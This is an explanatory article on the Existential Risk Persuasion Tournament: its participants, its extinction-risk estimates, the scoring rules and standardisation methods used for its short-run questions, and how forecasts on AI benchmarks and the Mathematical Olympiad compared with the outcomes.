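# Scoring the short-run questions of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

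## What was the tournament, and why did it ask about 2024 and 2030 as well as 2100?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about threats to humanity, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated how likely it is that artificial intelligence, nuclear weapons, pathogens or anything else will kill a large part of humanity, or almost all of it, by 2100. They also answered many smaller questions, such as those about AI test scores, malaria deaths and the price of hydrogen, and a good number of these had answers due in 2024. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) compares the predictions with the 38 answers known by mid-2025. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to use it, so accuracy on nearer questions is the obvious substitute, though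 it is much less clear whether it is a good one.

Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and Philip Tetlock run the research group FRI. Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, is known for tournaments in which ordinary volunteers forecast world events about as well as experts, and sometimes better. *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) gives Karger's account of how the XPT began. He and Tetlock applied for a grant in the summer of 2021. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published *The Precipice*, which included a table of his estimates of existential risk, and a number of people were claiming to have predicted the COVID-19 pandemic. Karger and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group thought about such risks. The estimates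 they found used "AI risk" for anything from AI annoying people to AI killing everyone, so the team spent about six months on definitions.

The two definitions that matter most are those of extinction and catastrophe. In the XPT, extinction means a fall of the human population below 5,000, and catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Both thresholds are high. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blogger's commentary on the results, notes that the Black Death killed perhaps a fifth of the world's people and still might not count as a catastrophe, because the deaths were spread over decades. A nuclear war that left survivors in bunkers and on remote islands would probably fall short of extinction.

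### Who took part

A superforecaster is a generalist with a proven record on short-range questions. According to Williams, who wrote up the biological questions with FRI, a person had to have either been labeled a superforecaster in a 2015 study by Mellers and colleagues or placed near the top of a later short-run tournament by Good Judgment Inc., which helped FRI with recruitment.

The standard for domain experts was looser. Phil Tetlock's research team posted an open call on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for a movement that gives much attention to risks to humanity's future. The team wanted people who had studied existential risk "formally or informally" and could spare at least three hours a week for 12 to 16 weeks. It offered $2,000 to $10,000, depending on engagement and accuracy. FRI also approached organisations that work on existential risk, university departments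 and research laboratories. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publication record and work history, and a third rater settled their disagreements.

The experts' level of experience varied widely. Of the 14 biorisk experts, eight were graduate students and one was a professor. Karger remembers about ten nuclear experts, and roughly 30 AI experts answered the questions on AI risk. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster whose account Astral Codex Ten quotes at length, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, though he met only a small fraction of the participants. The recruitment channels also affected who took part. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) 2023 report, as quoted in a reader's comment on FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.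 Williams warns against treating the biorisk experts as representative of their field, and FRI expects that they worry about catastrophe more than attendees at a typical biosecurity conference would.

FRI's publications differ on how many superforecasters and experts took part. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI risk questions with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while Williams reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams's figures must be right, and Hadshar's were evidently swapped, because Hadshar's own results table lists 88 superforecasters who answered the AI risk questions, and Williams reports that 89 superforecasters completed the survey before the tournament.

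### From private forecasts to mixed teams

Hadshar describes a process in four stages. Participants first made their forecasts alone, and FRI encouraged them to write down their reasons. FRI then grouped them into teams, which discussed the individual forecasts and produced a team forecast. Each team also kept a wiki, a shared document with the best argument for the team's median, the case for higher and lower figures that members found plausible, and the main points of disagreement. The plan from the start was to have superforecasters and experts argue with each other. In the sign-up form, *Expression of interest for the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, which used the XPT's working title, Phil Tetlock's research team promised to put subject-matter experts on teams with superforecasters. The medians that FRI reports for the main tournament come from the final stage, after this discussion.

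In practice the discussion was patchy. Participants who commented under FRI's announcement recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and being on teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about a pandemic. McCluskey thought the persuasion effort was spread too thinly because the organisers assigned each person at least 15 questions and encouraged everyone to answer more. Another commenter put the dropout rate at 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters. Only seven of the 14 biorisk experts completed the survey after the tournament.

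FRI worried that written arguments about engineered pathogens might be dangerous, so it collected estimates of catastrophe and extinction from pathogens outside the team process. It used separate surveys for these estimates and did not ask for reasons.

The organisers offered money for accuracy and for persuasion, and they wanted persuasion of a particular kind. A rationale was supposed to move other people towards the truth. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a white paper that laid out the reasoning three months before the tournament opened, proposed a formula for this:

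$$\text{persuasiveness} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left[(p_n - y_n)^2 - (p_n + \Delta_n - y_n)^2\right]$$

Here $p_n$ is the probability that reader $n$ gave before seeing the rationale, $\Delta_n$ is the change afterwards, and $y_n$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The first square is the reader's squared error before reading and the second is the squared error after, so the formula gives the average reduction in squared error. Suppose a reader moves from 30% to 50% on an event that then happens. The squared error falls from 0.49 to 0.25, and the author of the rationale scores 0.24. If the rationale had instead moved the reader down to 10%, the author would have lost 0.32. A persuasive but misleading argument therefore lowers its author's score, at least on questions with an answer.

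### The estimates for 2100

The figures below are medians: half the group gave a higher number and half a lower one.

| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |

The totals and the AI figures are easy to mix up, even for people close to the project. At one point in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger recalls the figures for extinction caused by AI as 6% and 1%, which are the totals for all causes.

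Subtracting one row from another also doesn't give the risk from everything else, because the experts' total covers experts from every field, while the AI rows cover only the AI experts. Even within one group, the medians don't add up. The superforecasters' medians for extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, pathogens and natural hazards sum to less than 0.5%, but their median for the total was 1%. Each median is the middle answer to a single question, and the person who gave the middle answer on AI may not be the one who gave it on nuclear war.

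The experts' median forecast was six times the superforecasters' for extinction from any cause, and about eight times for extinction from AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group had materially moved the other after four months of discussion, with incentives to share their best arguments.

### Why nobody can score the main question

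Waiting to see who was right does little to settle a dispute about 2100, unlike most forecasting disputes, and the 78-year delay is only part of the reason.

The superforecasters' median probability that AI would not cause extinction by 2100 was 99.62%, and the experts' was 97%. If AI has not caused extinction by then, someone who had thought the two estimates equally credible should favour the superforecasters' only slightly, at about 50.7% to 49.3%. Astral Codex Ten also describes survival as very weak evidence for either number. Extinction would favour the experts' estimate by a factor of about eight, but nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

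The same asymmetry distorts forecasters' incentives. A forecaster who cares only about prizes or reputation has no reason to give a high risk of extinction, because no one would be left to reward them if it happened. Asking about extinction by an earlier date does not fix this. The median forecast for extinction from AI by 2030 was 0.0001% among superforecasters and 0.02% among AI experts, and both will look right if no extinction occurs by then.

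### What the nearer dates were for

In their white paper, Karger and colleagues describe the difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions about extinction are the most relevant but have no usable answer, and questions that will soon have a clear answer, such as those about next year, may have little to do with extinction. They proposed asking both kinds and choosing near-term questions that would bear on the distant ones.

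The short-run questions could serve as warning signs, since fast progress in AI by 2024 might be a reason for anyone to revise an estimate of AI risk. They could also supply a track record. The people who gave a probability of extinction by 2100 also gave forecasts for 2024, and if some of them were much more accurate than others about 2024, their estimates for 2100 might deserve more weight.

For the first purpose the choice of question is everything, and the white paper has a good deal on how to choose. A useful warning sign must be likely enough to happen and must also change the odds of disaster if it does. A Chinese nuclear attack on Tokyo would raise the danger of nuclear extinction enormously, but the white paper's illustrative probability for it is below 0.00001, so a question about it would almost certainly teach nothing. Naval skirmishes in the South China Sea that kill a few people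 are far likelier, perhaps 1% to 10%, and barely shift the long-run risk. Good questions lie somewhere in between. Karger and colleagues proposed to find them with an "evidence ratio". Forecasters estimate the chance of a disaster X twice, first supposing that some earlier event A happens and then supposing that it does not:

$$\text{evidence ratio} = \frac{\left|\,\text{mean } p(X \mid A) - \text{mean } p(X \mid \text{not } A)\,\right|}{\varepsilon + \text{average spread of the forecasts in each case}}$$

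The spread is the standard deviation across forecasters, and ε seems to be there only to keep the denominator above zero. The ratio is large when A changes the average forecast a lot and forecasters largely agree about what would follow from it. Their example of a good A is an AI system that scores above 70% on a demanding programming test by 2030, while a bad one is a Red Sox win in the World Series, for which the ratio would be close to zero.

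The second purpose assumes that whatever makes someone accurate over two years also helps over eighty. The white paper did not present this as known. It expected accuracy to decline as the horizon lengthened but to stay above chance even for 2040, and it acknowledged that nobody knew how fast the decline would be. Williams calls it an open question whether the superforecasters' record, which rests largely on short-run questions, carries over to the XPT's longer ones.

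The 2024 questions can show only who was accurate over two years. With a second set for 2030, FRI can check whether the same people are accurate over eight. According to its announcement, FRI plans to measure over the coming decades how accuracy in 2024, 2030 and 2050 is correlated. If the forecasters who did well in 2024 do no better than the rest in 2030, there would be little reason to give their forecasts for 2100 extra weight. If they do better again, the case for extrapolating improves, although going from 2050 to 2100 would still mean assuming, without a test, that their accuracy carries over. Extinction questions also differ from ordinary forecasting questions in ways other than their date.

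### The questions by subject and date

The recruitment call listed four subjects (AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war) and three time horizons (under three years, ten years, and thirty years or more). The main dates in the finished tournament were 2024, 2030, 2050 and 2100.

The AI questions covered scores on standard tests of mathematics and general knowledge, the cost of training runs, the arrival of artificial general intelligence and the chance of extinction. The 14 biological questions, three of them compulsory, covered subjects including bioweapons, laboratory leaks, new vaccines and malaria. On climate, FRI asked about global temperature and about technology, such as the cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity and the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would capture from the air. The nuclear questions covered the use of nuclear weapons and the risk of catastrophe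 and extinction from them.

The number of questions depends on how they are counted. McCluskey gives 59. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, a summary of the 2025 results, gives 172. The larger number most likely counts each date separately. For example, FRI asked about extinction from AI by 2030, by 2050 and by 2100, which participants would treat as one question but scorers would count as three. The question about the price of hydrogen likewise covered both 2024 and 2030. An average of just under three dates for each of 59 questions would give 172, though some of the difference may come from questions with several parts, such as the one about biological weapons programmes, which asked about each country separately.

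By mid-2025, FRI had answers to 38 of the 172 questions, or 22%. Most of these were about 2024, and they covered bioweapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, nuclear weapons and AI progress. The next large batch, which includes more questions on AI and climate, is due in 2030.

### Reciprocal scoring for the distant dates

For forecasts about years after 2030, FRI needed another way to reward careful work, so it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Participants gave their own forecast and also predicted what the other superforecasters and the other experts would say. The closer these predictions were to each group's actual answers, the higher the score. Suppose someone put extinction from AI by 2100 at 10%, and guessed that the median would be 0.5% for superforecasters and 4% for experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%, so that person would have scored rather well. Their own 10%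 forecast would not have lowered the score, which depends on the two guesses.

The white paper's argument for paying people to predict opinions starts with skilled forecasters assigned at random to two teams that cannot communicate. Each team is asked to predict the other's median. Because the teams cannot collude, each has to work out what thoughtful people would conclude from the evidence, and the best way to do that is to study the evidence and reach its own conclusion. The organisers want honest effort to be the only equilibrium, meaning the only arrangement in which no team could gain by changing its approach alone. That requires rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical. The XPT's participants were less isolated than these teams, since they could read one another's reasons and many of the superforecasters already knew how their colleagues tended to think.

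A 2021 experiment by Karger and colleagues gives some evidence for the method on short-run questions. Forecasters who predicted each other's answers were often as accurate as forecasters who predicted the events themselves. Karger and colleagues also concede that teams may agree because they share a misconception. To test the method further, they proposed "shadowing", which pairs every question that has a real answer with a question about what other forecasters will say. Once the real answer is known, researchers can check whether the people who were good at predicting other forecasters were also good at predicting the event.

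Hadshar does not think there is enough evidence yet that people who are good at reciprocal scoring are also more accurate about the distant future. Such a link would matter because, in both groups, the participants who best predicted others' forecasts tended to give lower estimates of the risk of catastrophe and extinction.

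## How is a forecast scored once the answer is known?

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. The most obvious rule rewards forecasters for exaggerating. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a help page on a forecasting website, begins with this naive rule, under which the score is the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. An 80% forecast earns 0.8 if the event occurs and 0.2 if it does not. Someone who believes the chance is 80% can expect a score of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 from reporting 80%, but 0.8 from reporting 100%. Under this rule, forecasters should therefore round their forecasts to 0% or 100%.

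Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The two best known are the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For a yes-or-no question, let $p$ be the forecast probability, and let $y$ be 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

$$\text{Brier score} = (p-y)^2 \qquad\qquad \text{log score} = -\ln(\text{probability given to what happened})$$

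Lower is better for both. A short calculation shows why the Brier score is proper. If a forecaster believes that the chance is $q$ but reports $p$, the expected score is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The last term depends only on the belief. The term before it is zero when $p$ equals $q$, and any exaggeration makes it larger. The log score is also proper, but it penalizes exaggeration differently.

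### Confident misses and rare events

| Forecast | Did the event happen? | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Yes | 0.96 | 3.91 |
| 9% | Yes | 0.83 | 2.41 |
| 1% | No | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 5% | No | 0.0025 | 0.05 |

A Brier score cannot exceed 1, so making a badly wrong forecast more extreme adds little to the penalty. If the event happens, lowering the forecast from 2% to 0.1% adds less than 0.04 to the Brier score but raises the log score from 3.91 to 6.91. The log score for a forecast of exactly zero is infinite. In a table from Hickman, apparently for one very unlikely event in the XPT, the lowest forecast is zero at every stage of the tournament. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) moves forecasts of 0 and 1 in superforecasters' data to 0.001 and 0.999, because its formulas for combining forecasts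 also become infinite at the extremes. The same adjustment would cap the log score at 6.91.

Brier and log scores always rank forecasters in the same order on a single yes-or-no question, but they can rank them differently over many questions. Suppose 5 of 100 unlikely events happen, and one person gave each event a 2% chance while another gave each 9%. The 2% forecaster has a slightly better total Brier score (4.84 against 4.91), but the 9% forecaster has a better total log score (21.0 against 21.5).

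When an unlikely event doesn't happen, forecasters who gave it different low probabilities get nearly the same Brier score. The scores for forecasts of 1% and 5% differ by only 0.0024, although one forecast is five times the other. For an event that did happen, the difference between the scores for 2% and 9% is about 55 times as large. Dozens of questions about unlikely disasters could therefore show very little about which participants forecast better until one of the disasters happens.

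A proper rule also encourages honesty only if the forecaster cares about the score itself. Witkowski and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* that most competitions give prizes only to the highest-ranked entrants, which makes entrants care about beating one another. If ten people all believe that an event has a 60% chance and all report 60%, they tie, and each can expect a tenth of the prize. If one of them reports 61% instead, that person wins the whole prize if the event happens. In the XPT, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), prizes for accuracy on the 2024 and 2030 questions were to be awarded after those dates. Whether they encouraged honest forecasts depends on how the organisers divided the money.

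The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) summary of the 2025 results gives accuracy in standard deviations and does not name the underlying scoring rule. The Brier score is a reasonable guess for the yes-or-no questions, because FRI's white paper measured persuasiveness by squared error, and the institute's main measure for ForecastBench, its test of AI forecasters, also starts from Brier scores. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* describes this measure, the Brier Index, which FRI introduced in March 2026. The index puts Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 100%, where always giving coin-flip odds earns 50%. This conversion does not change any rankings, but switching to log scores might.

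### Forecasts of a quantity or a year

Some questions ask for a quantity, such as the price of hydrogen, or for the year of an event. Forecasters can answer with percentiles. A 95th percentile of $6 means that the forecaster sees a 95% chance of a price of $6 or less. Quantile loss gives each percentile its own score. If $\tau$ is the percentile written as a fraction, $q$ the value that the forecaster gave for it and $x$ the actual result, then

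$$L_\tau(q,x) = \begin{cases}\tau\,(x-q) & \text{if } x \ge q\\ (1-\tau)\,(q-x) & \text{if } x < q\end{cases}$$

Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. For a median, $\tau$ is 0.5, so the losses are 1.50 and 2.00. If a forecaster had given $6 as their 95th percentile, the loss would have been 0.95 × 1.50, or about 1.43. If the price had been $4 instead, the loss would have been 0.05 × 2, or 0.10. A result above someone's 95th percentile should be rare, so each dollar of error on that side adds 19 times as much to the loss. This weighting makes the rule proper, meaning that forecasters can't lower their expected loss by moving the figure up or down once they think it has exactly a 95% chance of being high enough.

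The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) uses the whole forecast distribution:

$$\text{CRPS} = \int \left(F(z) - \mathbf{1}[x \le z]\right)^2 dz$$

Here $F(z)$ is the forecast chance that the result is $z$ or lower, and the bracketed term is 1 if the result was $z$ or lower and 0 otherwise. In effect, the formula takes a Brier score at every possible threshold and adds them up. For a question about years, the sum has only a few terms. Suppose an event happens in 2025, and a forecaster had given it a 10% chance of happening by the end of 2024, 30% by the end of 2025, 60% by the end of 2026 and 100% by the end of 2027. The score is 0.1² + 0.7² + 0.4² + 0² = 0.66. Someone who had given 0%, 10%, 30% and 100% for the same years would score 1.30. If the event had not yet happened, a scorer could use only the years already past.

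Another way to ask about a quantity is to divide its possible values into ranges and have people give a probability for each. Zhu (2024) compared this format with percentiles in a conference poster. People's percentile answers were sometimes incoherent, such as a lower value for a higher percentile. Ranges had a different drawback in Zhu's simulations. Scores differed little when the result was close to what people expected. When it was far from expectations, the only forecasters who could get a perfect score were poor ones who had put extreme probabilities in the right place by luck. This is a reason to average scores over many questions.

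### Putting unlike questions on one scale

A plain average of the scores would mean nothing, because quantile losses for hydrogen are in dollars, those for carbon capture are in millions of tonnes, and Brier scores have no unit. If the errors were converted to percentages, carbon capture would dominate the average. Machines captured only 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, so the two groups' medians, 0.32 and 0.60, were too high by 3,100% and 5,900%. The hydrogen medians were too low by 40% and 53%. Hyndman, in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, warns that several popular measures can give infinite or undefined values, and proposes dividing each error by the average error on the earlier data used to fit the forecast.

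A standardised score compares each forecaster with the others who answered the same question:

$$z = \frac{\text{average score on the question} - \text{this forecaster's score}}{\text{standard deviation of the scores}}$$

Lower raw scores are better, and a positive $z$ means better than average. Suppose a forecaster has a loss of 1.00 on the hydrogen question, where the average is 1.50 and the standard deviation is 0.50. Their $z$ is +1. On a yes-or-no question, the same person has a Brier score of 0.03, where the average is 0.02 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so their $z$ is −0.5. Their average over the two questions is +0.25. Research on the Good Judgment Project, the tournament team that first picked out superforecasters, also used standardised Brier scores, as AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* explains.

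A standard deviation can describe the spread of scores on one question or the spread of participants' overall averages. The averages vary less because luck tends to cancel out over many questions. If 38 questions were independent and everyone were equally skilled, the standard deviation of people's averages would be only about 0.16 times that of scores on a single question. A lead of 0.2 single-question standard deviations would therefore be small on one question but quite large in the overall average. FRI equates a gap of 1.82 standard deviations with the distance from the 50th to the 3rd percentile of performance. This is the usual conversion for a bell curve, and it makes sense only if the unit is the spread of participants' overall scores.

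Standardising has a less obvious drawback for rare events. Suppose half the participants say 1% and the other half 5%. The standard deviation of their Brier scores is 0.0012 if nothing happens and 0.0388, about 32 times as large, if the event occurs. Dividing by these numbers inflates the trivial differences between scores when nothing happens and shrinks the important ones when the event occurs. The result is no longer a proper score. A further participant who believed in a 3% chance would get the best expected $z$ by reporting about 0.1%. If FRI standardised each question in this way, people who habitually give very low probabilities had an advantage on every disaster that did not happen. FRI's summary does not show whether it did.

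### Missing answers and final forecasts

In most tournaments, not everyone answers every question. Hickman's table lists 88 forecasts at the first stage, 57 at the second, 16 at the third and 69 at the fourth. Comparing raw averages would therefore be unfair to people who answered difficult questions. Someone who answered only questions about unlikely disasters might have an average Brier score of 0.001, while an equally skilled person who also answered a question with a surprising result might average 0.1.

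Standardised scores remove much of this problem, but not all of it, since each question has its own average. If only the most knowledgeable people answer a technical question, an average performance there gets a $z$ of zero although it may be very good. Atanasov (2023) notes that researchers generally compare forecasters with peers recruited in similar ways and working under equivalent conditions. Letting people choose their own questions weakens that comparison. Scores based on fewer questions are also noisier. With equal skill and independent questions, an average over four questions has a standard deviation of 0.5, three times that of an average over 38, so people who answered few questions will tend to fill the top and bottom of a ranking.

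Scorers can compare people only on questions that everyone answered, which loses data, or fill each gap with a typical forecast, which pulls people's scores towards the middle. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, including Karger, take a third approach from educational testing. Their item response model estimates properties of each question and each person together and allows for random error. Scorers can then judge a person's answers by the difficulty of the questions that person faced. FRI does not describe in its summary how it treated missing answers in the XPT.

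The XPT also collected more than one forecast from each person. Forecasters stopped updating on 31 October 2022, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, so it makes sense to score each person's last forecast from that autumn. Everyone made it with roughly the same news available, and it reflects whatever they had learned from the discussion. Metaculus has instead scored each day's forecast in its tournaments. In its worked example, one forecaster moves steadily from 20% to 35% over four days. If the event happens, that person's average daily Brier score is 0.53, but the last day's forecast alone scores 0.42. Daily scores reward people for being right early, which makes sense when they can update until the answer is known. It makes much less sense for the XPT, because forecasting closed more than a year before most of the answers were known.

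By the time they made their final forecasts, the superforecasters and the experts had spent months reading each other's arguments, so any similarity in their scores may partly reflect what they had shared. First-stage forecasts would be a better test of what each group knew on its own.

### The two mechanical baselines

FRI also compared the participants with two simple algorithms. The "no-change" baseline predicts that a quantity will keep its latest known value and that an event that hasn't happened yet won't happen. Trend extrapolation predicts that a quantity will keep changing as it has been. If a quantity was 10 in 2020, 12 in 2021 and 14 in 2022, the no-change forecast for 2024 is 14 and the trend forecast is 18.

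Trend extrapolation leaves more room for choice than that example suggests. If the yearly values are 10, 20 and 40, adding 20 each year gives 80 after two more years, while doubling each year gives 160, which is impossible on a test with a maximum of 100. The result also depends on how many past years are used to fit the trend. The comparison is fair only if the scorer makes these choices before looking at the answers.

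A baseline that gives a single number in effect puts all its probability on one value. Its CRPS is simply the distance between that number and the result. But under the log score, a no-change forecast of 0% would get an infinite penalty if the event happened even once, so the scorer would first have to add a small chance of change.

Forecasters often fail to beat these baselines. Medical Xpress (2024) reports on a study that compared dozens of COVID-19 models with nearly the same two baselines. More than two-thirds of the models did no better than assuming that case numbers would stay the same, and a third did no better than a straight-line trend. Individual XPT participants did not beat either of FRI's algorithms, partly because so many of the questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur.

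### The probability of the "achieved outcome"

For the AI questions, FRI reports the probability that each group assigned to the "achieved outcomes", a phrase it doesn't define in its summary. The meaning is clear for a yes-or-no question. For a test scored from 0 to 100, it could mean the chance of a score in some interval around the actual one, or the chance of a score at least that high. These two probabilities can be very different. Suppose a forecaster's median is 70 and the actual score is exactly 70. The forecaster gave a 50% chance to a score of 70 or more, but might have given only an 8% chance to a score between 69 and 71. A reported 8% would therefore be an excellent forecast if it refers to that interval, but a bad miss if it refers to all scores of 70 or more.

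The probability assigned to an achieved outcome is probably the chance of a result at least that high. The domain experts assigned 43.5% to the achieved outcome on QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on long texts. Half of a forecaster's probability lies between the 25th and 75th percentiles, so an interval holding 43.5% would have to be nearly that wide, which would be an odd way to describe one result. If 43.5% is instead the chance of a score at least that high, the score was a little above what the experts expected. FRI also calls the QuALITY result significantly higher than anticipated, which doesn't quite fit the experts' figure but fits the superforecasters' 20.1% better. For the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025, the natural equivalent is the chance of a gold medal by 2025, which the superforecasters put at 2.3%.

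If that is what FRI means, 50% is the right comparison for these probabilities. Some results will come in higher than a well-calibrated forecaster expected and others lower, so over many independent questions the chances they gave of a result "at least that high" will average about 50%. Group figures also don't show how much the forecasters disagreed. An average of 20% could come from a group in which everyone said 20%, or from one in which a fifth said 100% and the rest said 0%.

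A higher probability does not always mean a better forecast. Someone who had expected near-perfect scores on every test would have assigned almost 100% to each achieved outcome, however far the actual results fell short. The experts' higher probabilities show that they expected faster progress in AI than the superforecasters did. Determining whether they were also more accurate requires scoring their whole distributions with a proper scoring rule.

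## What did the resolved AI questions show?

AI systems did better than either group had expected on all four AI questions that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) highlights in its summary of the 2025 results. Three are about benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems for comparing AI systems. The fourth is about a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for secondary-school students. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened. For the benchmarks, this most likely means the chance of a score at least as high as the actual one.

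| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| IMO gold medal by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The last row shows the simple average of the four questions, which is 9.7% for the superforecasters and 24.6% for the experts. On every question, the experts gave the outcome between two and four times as much probability as the superforecasters did.

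Much the same advances in language models lay behind all four results, so they are not really separate wins for the experts. If the questions were independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four things would happen, and the experts' about 1 in 500, which is 65 times as likely. At the other extreme, if a single burst of progress would bring all four together, the chance of all four would equal each group's lowest figure, which is 2.3% for the superforecasters and 8.6% for the experts, a ratio of less than four. The results favour the experts in both cases, but how strongly depends on how closely the four are linked.

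Some accounts give the deadline for the benchmark questions as the end of 2024, and others give June 2025. The end of 2024 is probably right, because three related questions, on training costs, chip prices and the efficiency of image recognition, all specify it. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* gives their wording. The June date seems to come from other forecasts about the same tests. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, started a contest in 2021 that asked for the best scores on 30 June of each year up to 2025, as his *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) explains. A separate Metaculus series on MATH, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022), closed on 29 June 2025. The dates are also easy to confuse because FRI scored only the questions it could answer by mid-2025.

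### MATH

MATH is a benchmark of problems from contests for strong US high-school students. The problems aren't multiple choice, so a system has to produce the answer itself. Planned Obsolescence's blog post *Language models surprised us* reports that computer science undergraduates scored between 40% and 90%. They had an hour for 20 problems and had to calculate by hand, so they may have been short of time. The best model scored about 7% when the benchmark came out in January 2021. Its creators noted that accuracy was rising only slowly as models grew, and thought that substantial progress would need better algorithms as well as larger models.

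The best published score was still about 7% when the tournament opened in June 2022. At the end of that month, the paper on Google's Minerva model reported 50.3%. The superforecasters evidently did not take this into account in their first forecasts, made around July. Their 95th percentile for 2024 was 55%, so they saw only a 5% chance of a score more than about five points above Minerva's.

By October they had raised their forecasts a good deal. The AI experts' final median for 2024 was about 80%, and their 95th percentile was 95%. The superforecasters' final 95th percentile was between 89% and 95%, a range that follows from Steinhardt's August 2023 calculation using the Metaculus crowd's forecasts. The crowd's median for 2024 was then 88.9%, and its forecasts implied a 25% chance that the result would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 15% chance that it would exceed the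 experts'.

Metaculus' *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset* (2021), a question about the best score by 2025, resolved at 94.8%. An expert whose 95th percentile was 95% would have given barely more than a 5% chance to a score of 94.8% or higher, but FRI reports 21.4% for the group. A score in the high 80s would fit FRI's figures better. FRI may have used a lower score than Metaculus did, or a minority of experts who expected nearly perfect scores may have raised the group's figure.

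People could reasonably disagree about which scores to count. By August 2023, a version of GPT-4 that could write and run its own code had reached 84.3%. Some people objected to counting that score because many contest problems are much easier with a calculator, and the undergraduates had worked without one.

### MMLU and QuALITY

MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with questions from sources such as practice tests for graduate school admission. Random guessing earns about 25%. GPT-3 scored 44% in 2020, and by June 2022 the best score was 68%. The benchmark's estimate for human experts answering questions in their own fields is 89.8%.

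The superforecasters' 95th percentile for 2024 must have been very close to that human level. In August 2023 the Metaculus crowd's median was 90.2%, and its forecast implied roughly even odds that the result would exceed the superforecasters' figure. It implied a 30% chance that the result would exceed the experts' 95th percentile, so the experts' figure was a little higher than the superforecasters'.

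GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, less than five months after the forecasts closed. This was about four points below the top of the superforecasters' range, with 21 months left until the end of 2024, so both groups' ranges were already at risk of being exceeded. The final probabilities of 7.2% from the superforecasters and 25% from the experts put the result at about the 93rd and 75th percentiles of their respective forecasts.

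At least one participant could have forecast the MMLU question much more accurately, having learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. This person skipped the question for that reason, so the tournament's forecasts left out some of the most useful information any participant had. Using that information might have meant breaking a promise of secrecy.

QuALITY is a reading test with multiple-choice questions about long passages. A system has to connect details that may be thousands of words apart, which was difficult for the language models of 2022. Metaculus has a question on a harder subset of the test, scored like the old SAT, an American college entrance exam. Each wrong answer loses a fraction of a point, so guessing gains nothing on average. The meaning of a percentage on QuALITY therefore depends on the subset and the scoring.

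The result here was close to the middle of the experts' forecast and at about the 80th percentile of the superforecasters' forecast. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see a result that high one time in five. The experts' misses on MATH and MMLU were also fairly ordinary individually, and the Olympiad result was the only one they had given less than a 10% chance.

### The Mathematical Olympiad

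A good score on MATH does not imply a good score at the Olympiad. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, describes the format in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Contestants have four and a half hours to solve three problems on each of two days. They write full proofs, which human graders mark from 0 to 7. A correct final answer without a proof earns at most one point. Roughly the top 8% of contestants win gold.

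Few people concluded from the 2022 jump in MATH scores that an AI would soon win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. A mathematician who commented on *AI forecasting one year in* was surprised that Metaculus' forecast date for the medal had hardly moved after Minerva. Two years later, two Google DeepMind systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together solved four of the six Olympiad problems.

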